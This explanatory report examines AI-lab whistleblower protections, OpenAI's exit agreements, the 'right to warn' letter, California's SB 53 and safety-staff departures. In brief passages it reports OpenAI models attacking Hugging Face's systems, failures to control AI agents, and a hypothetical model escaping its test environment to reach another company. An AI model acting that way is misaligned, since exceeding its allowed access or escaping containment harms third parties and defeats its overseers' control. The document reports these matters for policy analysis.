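Members of Congress sent OpenAI three letters about the agreements that summer. On 22 July, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other terms it could use to penalise critics, such as exclusion from tender offers (Senator Schatz's office, 2024).

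Kwon replied on 31 July. He gave the assurance about non-disparagement, with an exception for mutual agreements, NDTV reported. He also wrote that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and had told staff in May and July that it would not. He did not rule out excluding people from tender offers, though the senators had asked about this.

The reply also describes OpenAI's internal reporting channel, the kind of channel that SB 53's sponsors praised. According to Kwon, OpenAI introduced an anonymous "Integrity Line" for concerns about AI safety and legal violations in March 2024, about two months before the exit agreements became public, so it was not a response to the scandal. On 8 August, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan of Massachusetts asked how many reports the line had received and how many had gone to the board. They also asked whether the employee handbook or the contracts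 would prevail if the two conflicted, which an employee would have needed to know before calling a regulator.

On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa asked OpenAI how many requests it had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, what the information was, and whether the company had allowed each disclosure (Grassley, 2024). This was the most useful question because a full answer could have shown whether the consent requirement had ever blocked a report about risk, though it would have missed employees who never asked. When the Press Herald reported on the letter, OpenAI had not given Grassley's staff the agreements they had requested, but his deadline was still two weeks away.

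### Agreements at other labs

There is much less evidence about other companies. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that it had used non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. One of its co-founders wrote on LessWrong that the company had never tied these terms to vested equity and was removing them. By the co-founder's account, a person leaving Anthropic could refuse to sign and lose only the severance pay.

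This partly supports the sponsors' statement that AI companies "in general" used broad agreements, since at least two leading labs asked some departing staff not to criticise them. But the threat to vested equity, which made OpenAI's terms so hard to refuse, seems to have been exceptional. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

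Equity can discourage criticism even without a contract, because a shareholder who damages the company's reputation may also damage her own savings. A researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He had been there four months, and vesting began at six. Employees who leave early normally lose unvested equity, so this was not a clawback. His point was that having no stake made him easier to believe. No whistleblower law can remove that financial interest for a colleague who still has equity.

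### Did anyone withhold information about risk?

To show that the agreements caused an information gap, one would need to find someone who withheld a fact about serious risk from officials because of the agreements. Kohn's statement comes closest to alleging this. He asked the SEC to investigate misconduct that employees "may have been intimidated from disclosing", but he described this only as a possibility and gave no example.

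Some of the people involved said that agreements affected them or their colleagues. William Saunders told Business Insider that the open letter of June 2024 was written partly because OpenAI required people to sign non-disclosure agreements. A participant in the LessWrong discussion reported meeting many people who seemed constrained by such agreements, and thought that most people who are unsure of their legal position share almost nothing. Another participant, who had signed OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements about three times for short visits and a month of work, found them reasonable. These accounts don't show what the constrained people knew.

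In 2022 Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. The public learned of this only in June 2024, when Kokotajlo told the press that some employees believed it had happened. Microsoft denied it, then conceded, according to Warren and Trahan. Insiders had therefore known about a lapse in OpenAI's safety process for well over a year. The exit agreement cannot explain why Kokotajlo didn't speak up earlier, because he never signed it. His confidentiality obligations might explain it, or he may not have thought the matter worth raising sooner.

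In May 2024, OpenAI released former staff from its ban on criticism, which provides a rough test of whether the ban had been holding back serious facts. If it had, some of them should have emerged in the following weeks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written in June, found the specific allegations thin and called the Bing incident the only concrete complaint Kokotajlo had made. It also said that other agreements, which employees had signed as a condition of working at OpenAI, still prevented them from saying more, which could explain why so little emerged.

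A simpler explanation is that many former employees had nothing alarming to reveal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* in May 2024 that the people he had met while working with the company were "dead serious" about getting AI right, though he admitted that he had mostly dealt with those who cared about safety. His impression is only weak evidence, because earnest colleagues can still overlook a danger or lose an argument about one.

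The ban on criticism could still have deprived officials of useful judgement, even if it hid no facts. Officials may need insiders to tell them which published results matter. A former employee who told a regulator that managers had taken one of those results too lightly would have criticised the company without revealing a secret, and the exit agreement most clearly discouraged that kind of judgement. Much of this criticism would reach the public through the press, where SB 53's protection for reports to government would not apply.

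The confidentiality obligations that employees accept on joining are more likely than a ban on criticism to stop them from disclosing facts. OpenAI kept these obligations in 2024 when it stopped asking departing staff never to criticise it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than two years later, in autumn 2026, the company fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

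## What did the "right to warn" letter claim?

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They claimed that AI companies know things about the dangers of their systems that outsiders don't, and that employees who could disclose this information have too little protection. They offered almost no evidence for this, but later events and legal analysis support most of it.

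OpenAI had dropped its lifelong ban on criticism about two weeks before the letter. The signers wanted much more, including protection for employees who publicly disclose confidential information about risks.

### Who signed

Eleven of the letter's thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who used to work there. Seven people signed by name, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. The four current OpenAI employees and two former ones signed anonymously, so Nanda was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

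The signers were a small, self-selected group, mostly from one company. This limits the letter as evidence that employees fear retaliation, because thirteen signatures can't show how many colleagues felt the same. It matters little for the letter's claims about the law, since their accuracy doesn't depend on who signed.

A later petition, Pacing the Frontier, attracted far more signers. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI and technology companies signed it to urge the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to Kelly Services' news digest *Technology & innovation*. But the signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Employees risk much less by signing alongside their bosses than by criticising their bosses' contracts, so the petition doesn't show that the fear expressed in 2024 was rare or had gone away.

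### How well the claims have held up

All nine of the letter's references support the point that companies, governments and experts have acknowledged serious risks from AI. The signers cited nothing for their claims about secrecy, the law or retaliation.

The "right to warn" letter said that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. Some of this is obvious, since any company knows more than the public about a product it hasn't released. But some evidence suggested that the problem went further. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, had said on a podcast in May 2024 that Sam Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, The Spokesman-Review reported. If she was right, even the board, which was legally responsible for overseeing OpenAI,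 could not tell how well those processes worked.

Events in 2026 made the claim more convincing. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) pointed out that OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Koch, who founded an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, is hardly neutral, but Altman conceded that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked". More than two dozen sources expressed alarm in November about the widening gap between AI's power and human control, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Outsiders can't check fears about models that only the companies have used.

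The signers also wrote that companies had only weak duties to share such information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. In California, SB 53 now requires large developers to publish some of this information. The federal approach is still largely voluntary. Koch describes an accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

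The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. This is the best-supported of their claims. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) found it still true for most of the United States two years later. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", but private-sector employees generally have protection only for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though the article names New York as an exception. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch could not say whether existing law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment and reach another company's systems, and who warned a government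 agency.

The signers overstated the problem when they wrote that confidentiality agreements blocked them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. In California, section 1102.5 already protected reports to government about any concern that involved a breach of law. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), reminded the governor's experts of that section, which their draft did not mention. If the experts missed it, the signers may well have missed it too. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* similarly suggests that financial whistleblower laws may protect AI employees more than they realise, if they can frame their concerns to fit.

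The claim about fear is the hardest to assess. The signers wrote only that "some of us" reasonably feared retaliation, given past cases across the industry, and they named none. OpenAI's exit agreements were one good reason for fear. According to The Spokesman-Review, The Washington Post had also reported in December 2023 that senior OpenAI leaders were worried about retaliation from Altman. Evidence from other companies is less relevant. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) collects whistleblowing cases by company, but one of them is a dispute about harassment rather than AI risk, in which an Alibaba executive sued an employee for defamation after she publicly accused him of ignoring her complaint.

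OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 is more directly relevant to the claim. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

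In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also wrote that until then staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that OpenAI encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. People who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter their former employer, so this is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's safety staff did not live in constant fear in the period before the firings. It is weaker evidence about 2024, since at least one of the three, Jasmine Wang, rejoined the company only in 2025.

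### What the signers asked for

The signers addressed their requests to companies and did not propose a law. They asked each company to promise four things:

- to make no agreement that bans criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits;
- to provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
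- to support open criticism, including criticism in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risk "after other processes have failed".

The promise about confidential information is the most controversial, and the signers limited it. They accepted that employees should not release such information unnecessarily and should use an adequate anonymous channel first, once one exists. Until then, they wrote, employees should be free to raise concerns publicly. A company could therefore have avoided most public disclosures by building a channel its staff trusted.

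### Trade secrets and trust

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It already had an anonymous Integrity Line, which OpenAI (2026) dates to April 2024, a month later than the date Jason Kwon gave senators. But reports to that hotline went to company staff, and the signers also wanted a route to regulators and outside experts.

Companies' most common objection is that whistleblowing could expose trade secrets. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied on this ground against laws that contain whistleblower protections, although Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures, and cited national security as a reason.

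The objection has little force against open criticism, from which the signers had already excluded trade secrets, but it is much stronger against publishing confidential information. A detailed account of how a model helps make a weapon could itself be dangerous, and the employee would have to judge alone whether other processes had failed. Letting her report the details confidentially to a regulator or an independent expert would avoid most of this danger, so this outside channel is arguably the most valuable thing the signers requested.

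Another worry is that managers who expect leaks may trust safety staff less and tell them less, leaving them with less to report. OpenAI made a version of this argument in October 2026. ABC News reported that the company defended the three dismissals by saying that its work depends on "a high degree of trust". Korbak and colleagues also appealed to trust, but argued that people close to the risks need to work openly with each other and with outside experts. Neither gave evidence of how large these effects are.

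### What companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic dropped non-disparagement terms from their standard agreements in 2024. OpenAI did so before the letter appeared. Other technology companies still use contracts to restrict criticism. Transformer reports that Meta enforced an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her book criticizing the company.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, becoming the first leading AI company to do so. The original was three pages long. A much longer version, dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), allows anyone working for the company to report a safety concern anonymously through the Integrity Line. Under it, employees may also report to outside authorities without notifying OpenAI first, and the California Attorney General's hotline is listed as an option for "potentially catastrophic safety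 issues". This is a clear improvement, since whistleblowers alleged in 2024 that OpenAI required employees to get its consent for such reports.

OpenAI's policy treats safety concerns less strictly than ordinary misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to follow up and tell the employee when the review has ended, and it says the review is not a formal investigation. The compliance team works with experts to decide whether the concern goes to the board's safety committee. The policy does not offer the independent expert organisation that the signers wanted, and it lists "media leaks" of confidential information as misconduct.

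Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Employees can report anonymously through an outside service. Reports go to Jared Kaplan, the officer in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern Kaplan. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of how well it complies. These details come from *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the nonprofit that Koch founded.

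On 30 July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign calling on six AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, which only OpenAI had done (Whistleblowing International Network, *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*, 2025). More than 35 signatories joined. Koch told Transformer that one company, which he declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. By January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Google's general code of conduct contains reporting channels and a promise of no retaliation, so the lack of a published policy doesn't mean that DeepMind's employees have no way to report concerns.

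It is hard to say how much of this the letter or the campaign caused. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new policy significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, but OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. SB 53 had also taken effect less than two weeks earlier. AIWI noted that the policy still did not commit OpenAI to several of the law's requirements, including monthly updates to the person reporting and quarterly reports to directors, though OpenAI may meet them in practice.

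### Do employees know and trust the channels?

Nobody has published a survey that answers this with a stated sample and percentages. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that "a large share" of the insiders it interviewed did not know or understand their company's system, but does not give the number interviewed. It also quotes an anonymous survey in which one respondent found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures and another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken the whistleblowing training. These remarks show how a channel could fail even if its written procedures look sound, but they could have come from a handful of unhappy people.

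Better survey data may come from a questionnaire that AIWI and Coventry University designed for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, which was open in mid-2026. It covers what concerns employees might raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, and AIWI does not plan to compare companies. The results will still come from volunteers, and employees who most distrust their employer may be either more or less likely than others to respond.

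The companies also answered questions for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) about who can receive a report and whether former employees have fewer rights than current ones. Their answers describe the channels management has set up but don't show whether anyone would use them.

### What SB 53 took up

SB 53 adopted much of the letter's request for an anonymous channel. It requires large developers to run one, but gives employees no route to an independent expert organisation. Its definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees, who made up eight of the letter's thirteen signers.

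The legislature only partly met the letter's request on agreements, since a company may still ask departing staff never to criticise it in public. The law also covers fewer dangers than the letter, which mentioned inequality, manipulation and misinformation as well as loss of control. A covered employee who reports a danger under SB 53 must connect it to a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced by Senator Grassley in May 2025, which would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger without requiring that connection. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

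The largest gap in SB 53 is that it doesn't protect employees who go public when other channels fail. If an employee reports a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, hears nothing and then calls a newspaper, the new chapter doesn't protect that call. Some evidence suggests that outside pressure works. AIWI examined six cases with named whistleblowers and found that all six had tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed each time. But a collection of well-known whistleblowers leaves out people whose employers quietly fixed the problem and people whom everyone ignored.

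European law comes closer to what the signers wanted. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, it may protect an employee who goes to the media if she has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time. It may also protect her if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that going to the authorities would expose her to retaliation. The EU rules cover potential breaches of EU law, but member states can go further. Irish law, according to the policy, also covers actions that endanger health, safety or the environment. An employee in Dublin may therefore be able to tell a journalist about a danger that regulators have ignored, even if it breaks no law. Her colleague in San Francisco can report such a danger only if it is catastrophic, and only to the government or within the company.

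## What do the safety-team departures show?

Most of the safety staff who left OpenAI and explained why said they disagreed with the company's priorities or no longer trusted its leaders. Few revealed new facts about danger. The departures are therefore weaker evidence of an information gap than they first appear, though some did bring out facts that OpenAI had not published.

The table lists the departures that people cite most often, along with some later ones at OpenAI and its competitors.

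| Person | Departure | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, researcher, OpenAI | Resigned, February 2024 | Loss of trust in the company |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher, OpenAI | Resigned, April 2024 | Loss of trust in leaders |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, Superalignment researcher, OpenAI | Dismissed, April 2024 | Disputed |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist, OpenAI | Resigned, May 2024 | A new project |
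| Jan Leike, co-head of Superalignment, OpenAI | Resigned, May 2024 | Disagreement about priorities |
| Miles Brundage, adviser on AGI readiness, OpenAI | Resigned, October 2024 | Independence and freedom to publish |
| Rosie Campbell, policy researcher, OpenAI | Resigned, late 2024 | Changes at the company, including the end of her team |
| Steven Adler, safety researcher, OpenAI | Announced January 2025 | Alarm at the pace of the whole industry |
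| Igor Babuschkin, co-founder, xAI | Resigned, August 2025 | A new investment firm |
| Mrinank Sharma, safeguards researcher, Anthropic | Resigned, February 2026 | Personal values and other work |
| Coxon, researcher, Anthropic | Resigned, September 2026 | A general warning about AI |
| David Robinson, author of safety reports, OpenAI | Resigned, October 2026 | Disagreement about priorities and culture |

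### Trust and priorities

Kokotajlo said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI" (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI uses "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Saunders told senators he had "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own.

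People can lose trust by watching how their managers behave, as well as by seeing something secret. One researcher who left OpenAI later wrote in a forum discussion that distrust of the leadership had been a significant factor in their decision and bad safety policies had not. The researcher added that if the policies had been the reason, they would have tried harder to learn about OpenAI's security measures before leaving. A regulator who interviewed this person about security might therefore have learned very little.

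Sutskever's case shows the opposite problem, that a polite resignation can conceal serious doubts. He wrote in his farewell post that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely, and mentioned a new project that mattered to him personally. But in 2023, as a board member, he had written a memo accusing Sam Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Click2Houston (2026) reported that he confirmed this in May 2026 when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI, but the verdict doesn't settle whether Sutskever was right about Altman. Fortune's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light* (2025) reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, also distrusted Altman.

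These doubts were mostly about honesty. The New Yorker obtained memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The memos would have been much more useful to an official deciding whether to rely on OpenAI's word than to one trying to find out whether a particular model was dangerous.

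Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities, writing on 17 May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and agreed that the company had to keep improving its safety work. Kahn reported that they wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to control future ones. Outsiders could have debated that strategy without confidential information, but they could not have known about the shortage of computing power until Leike disclosed it.

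Robinson, who resigned more than two years later, made a similar complaint. He had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he was well placed to know what the company's disclosures left out. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called OpenAI's culture "broken" and argued that its method of trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reported that he cited the attack on Hugging Face, which was already public, as evidence. OpenAI said it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson thinks AI labs should run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, a view that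 people can judge from the public record alone.

### Other motives

Brundage gave the fullest account of his reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He said he wanted to work on problems across the whole industry, be less biased and publish more freely. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's limits, but they had become too much for him. OpenAI then divided his AGI Readiness team among other teams.

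He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. Many people took this as a whistleblower's warning, but he added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree, and that being ready now is a different question from being on track to be ready in time. He recommended working at OpenAI to most people who could get a job there.

Campbell left soon afterwards. According to Futurism, she told colleagues she was "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year" and mentioned Brundage's departure and the end of the team. She later testified in the Musk case, where OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported the exchange. Her answer doesn't contradict her earlier concern,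 which was about changes at OpenAI and not how it compared with a competitor.

Several departures that became public in 2025 and 2026 are even weaker evidence of hidden danger. Adler, who had already left OpenAI, wrote on X in January 2025 that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development, but he was criticising a race among all the labs. Babuschkin left xAI to fund safety research and new companies. Sharma said he hoped to study poetry, and his public letter to his Anthropic colleagues warned of a world in peril from several connected crises, only one of which was AI.

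### Why did OpenAI fire Aschenbrenner?

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, and he and the company disagree about why. The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks.

That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He said he sent it to some board members after a major security incident and received a formal warning for doing so. When OpenAI later fired him, he said, it told him the memo was why he was being dismissed rather than warned again. He said the alleged leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive.

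OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. Nobody has published the memo, the warning or the dismissal letter, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both accounts could also be partly true, because a company might have a real rule against sharing documents and enforce it more harshly against an employee who has annoyed management.

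His case bears more directly on whistleblower protections than any of the resignations. By his own account, he took a specific security concern to the people responsible for overseeing the company and was punished for it. The public heard about the memo only because he described it after losing his job.

Saunders gave some support to Aschenbrenner's concern in September 2024. He told senators that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Aschenbrenner was worried mainly about foreign governments rather than insiders, but a government could recruit an insider. This is probably the clearest new fact about serious risk that departing staff made public. Saunders disclosed it seven months after he resigned, when a Senate subcommittee gave him an occasion to do so.

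### The promise of 20% of computing power

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and promised, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The 20% was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, according to the New Yorker investigation.

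Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn it never received anything close to that. OpenAI reviewed each team's allocation every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews. Senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests, which held back its more ambitious projects. Five of the sources said the problem became worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start.

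Reporters did not obtain a figure until April 2026. The New Yorker, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, found that four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share of the company's compute at one to two per cent. One researcher said most of that compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool".

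The 20% that OpenAI promised and the 2% that The New Yorker reported are shares of different totals, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that OpenAI broke its promise. The promise covered a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, an amount that would stay fixed however many chips the company bought later. The New Yorker's figure is a share of all the company's compute, which was presumably growing.

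The schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the last. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The team should then have had 20,000 chips immediately under the first reading, 5,000 under the second and perhaps only 1,000 or 2,000 under the third. If the company had tripled its chips by the following spring, 2% of the new total would be 6,000, enough to satisfy the second and third readings. Even if every insider's account is accurate, OpenAI could argue that it had not yet broken its promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027.

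This defence is less convincing because OpenAI disbanded the team after Sutskever and Leike resigned, telling the remaining staff, about 25 people, that they would move elsewhere in the company. In July 2024, Senator Schatz's office published questions from five senators, the first of which was whether OpenAI would honour the 20% commitment. NDTV reported that Jason Kwon said it would, but that he now described the commitment as covering safety research in general. In its original announcement, OpenAI said many teams would contribute, which partly supports Kwon's description. But it reserved the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", a narrower purpose than safety. For example, Kwon's version would cover work on stopping today's chatbots from giving offensive answers, which the original probably would not.

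To check the promise, an outsider would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much it had since used for this research, and which work it counted toward the promise. Kwon's answer about the commitment included none of this information. Insiders knew at least roughly how much the team was getting, but Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both.

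For about ten months, OpenAI's public promise gave a misleading picture of how much computing power its safety team was receiving, and it took a resignation and several anonymous sources to correct it. The team's research addressed a future problem, so a shortage of chips for it did not make GPT-4 any more dangerous to the people using it in 2024. The shortage was still a good reason for officials to put less weight on OpenAI's other voluntary promises.

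### Could the departures have ordinary explanations?

Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the long-term safety of AGI and that about 16 remained. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he described the others as "individually giving up". Some turnover is normal, especially in a young industry, and Robinson described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years.

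But normal turnover probably doesn't explain a loss this large. If a fifth of OpenAI's staff left in an ordinary year, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, but Kokotajlo's figures imply a loss of 14. OpenAI's workforce also grew by nearly 1,000 people, to 1,700, over roughly the same period, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. The company could presumably have replaced the researchers if it had wanted to.

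The count itself is weak because it was one former employee's estimate and depended on whom he considered an AGI safety researcher. It left out people working on the safety of current models. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some members of the old Superalignment team moved to groups where they could continue similar research. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes suggested that mixing safety researchers with everyone else might be better than keeping them apart, though he thought the critics had good reason to be sceptical.

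Competitors' job offers explain some of the departures. Leike, Todor Markov and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman all moved to Anthropic, and Schulman later joined Murati's new company. OpenAI also hired its current head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic in February 2026, according to TechCrunch, and few people would treat his move as proof that Anthropic was hiding a danger. A safety researcher who changes employers may want better pay, more computing power or managers who share her views, and an outsider usually can't tell these motives apart. Job offers are a poor explanation for Kokotajlo's departure, however, because he expected that refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers would cost him most of his family's wealth.

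Press coverage makes the pattern look clearer than it is, because reporters cover researchers who resign with a warning and not those who leave for ordinary personal reasons. Goldman named eight researchers who had left besides Sutskever and Leike, but gave none of their reasons, and Kokotajlo could only guess that they agreed with him. One resignation can also produce many stories, all of them evidence of only one person's views. Within about a day of Robinson's essay, TechCrunch, Bloomberg, Business Insider and The Next Web had all reported it, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) had reprinted Bloomberg's article in India.

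Public complaints may also understate concern, because until May 2024 most people who left OpenAI signed a promise never to criticise it. The publicised resignations from before then leave out anyone who had complaints and kept that promise. Counting public complaints could therefore overestimate or underestimate how many people were worried, and nobody has interviewed a representative sample of departing employees.

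The employees who stayed are the hardest group to interpret. Kokotajlo had friends who were still working on AGI safety at OpenAI, and they had presumably seen much of what he had. Their decision to stay is some evidence that people could draw different conclusions from the facts inside the company. But people may stay at a company that worries them because they hope to improve it. Goldman (2024) reported that Leike ended his resignation posts by telling OpenAI's employees he was counting on them to change its culture. Others may need the job, and Kahn's sources who feared dismissal were presumably still working there.

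### What the pattern can still support

The departures are fairly good evidence that many people hired to work on long-term risk thought OpenAI's management was not taking it seriously enough. Kokotajlo, Saunders and Leike held different jobs and reached the same view, and Kahn's sources independently confirmed Leike's account of the computing shortage. Robinson's similar complaint in 2026 makes it harder to explain the problem as a quarrel left over from the failed removal of Altman.

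The departures are much weaker evidence that the public was missing information about a danger. Brundage, who had advised OpenAI's executives and board, wrote in October 2024 that the models inside the labs were not much more capable than those available to everyone. He thought there was already plenty of public information to justify urgent action. His view is less reassuring now, since insiders in late 2026 were expressing alarm about unreleased models. But it shows that someone could leave OpenAI very worried about AI without believing that the decisive facts were secret.

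Resignations are also an unreliable way for such facts to come out. In September 2026, a letter to OpenAI published by the U.S. Senate (2026) cited a Time report in which an OpenAI staff member said that incidents like the company's recent failures to control its AI agents "have been happening for a while". The public learned this without a resignation, because someone spoke to a reporter.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what the company published, and that this had a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. An official might never have noticed that such research was missing. Kokotajlo gave no example of a paper that OpenAI had suppressed, so the claim is hard to assess. Brundage gave a more specific lead in his post, writing that he had already told the executives and the board "a fair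 amount" about what OpenAI needed to do to prepare for AGI and where the gaps were, but he did not list those gaps publicly.

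## Would disclosure duties have revealed what insiders knew?

SB 53's disclosure duties probably would not have revealed what insiders knew, at least in the four cases at OpenAI where they most clearly knew something about safety that officials didn't. Those cases are a test of GPT-4 in India without an agreed review, a hacker's theft of information from internal messages, a rushed round of safety tests, and inaccurate information that a former director says Sam Altman gave the board. If the duties had applied and OpenAI had obeyed them, the public would have learned more about its safety procedures, but probably not the facts that troubled its staff. None of those facts was a hidden danger to many lives, which limits how much the cases can prove.

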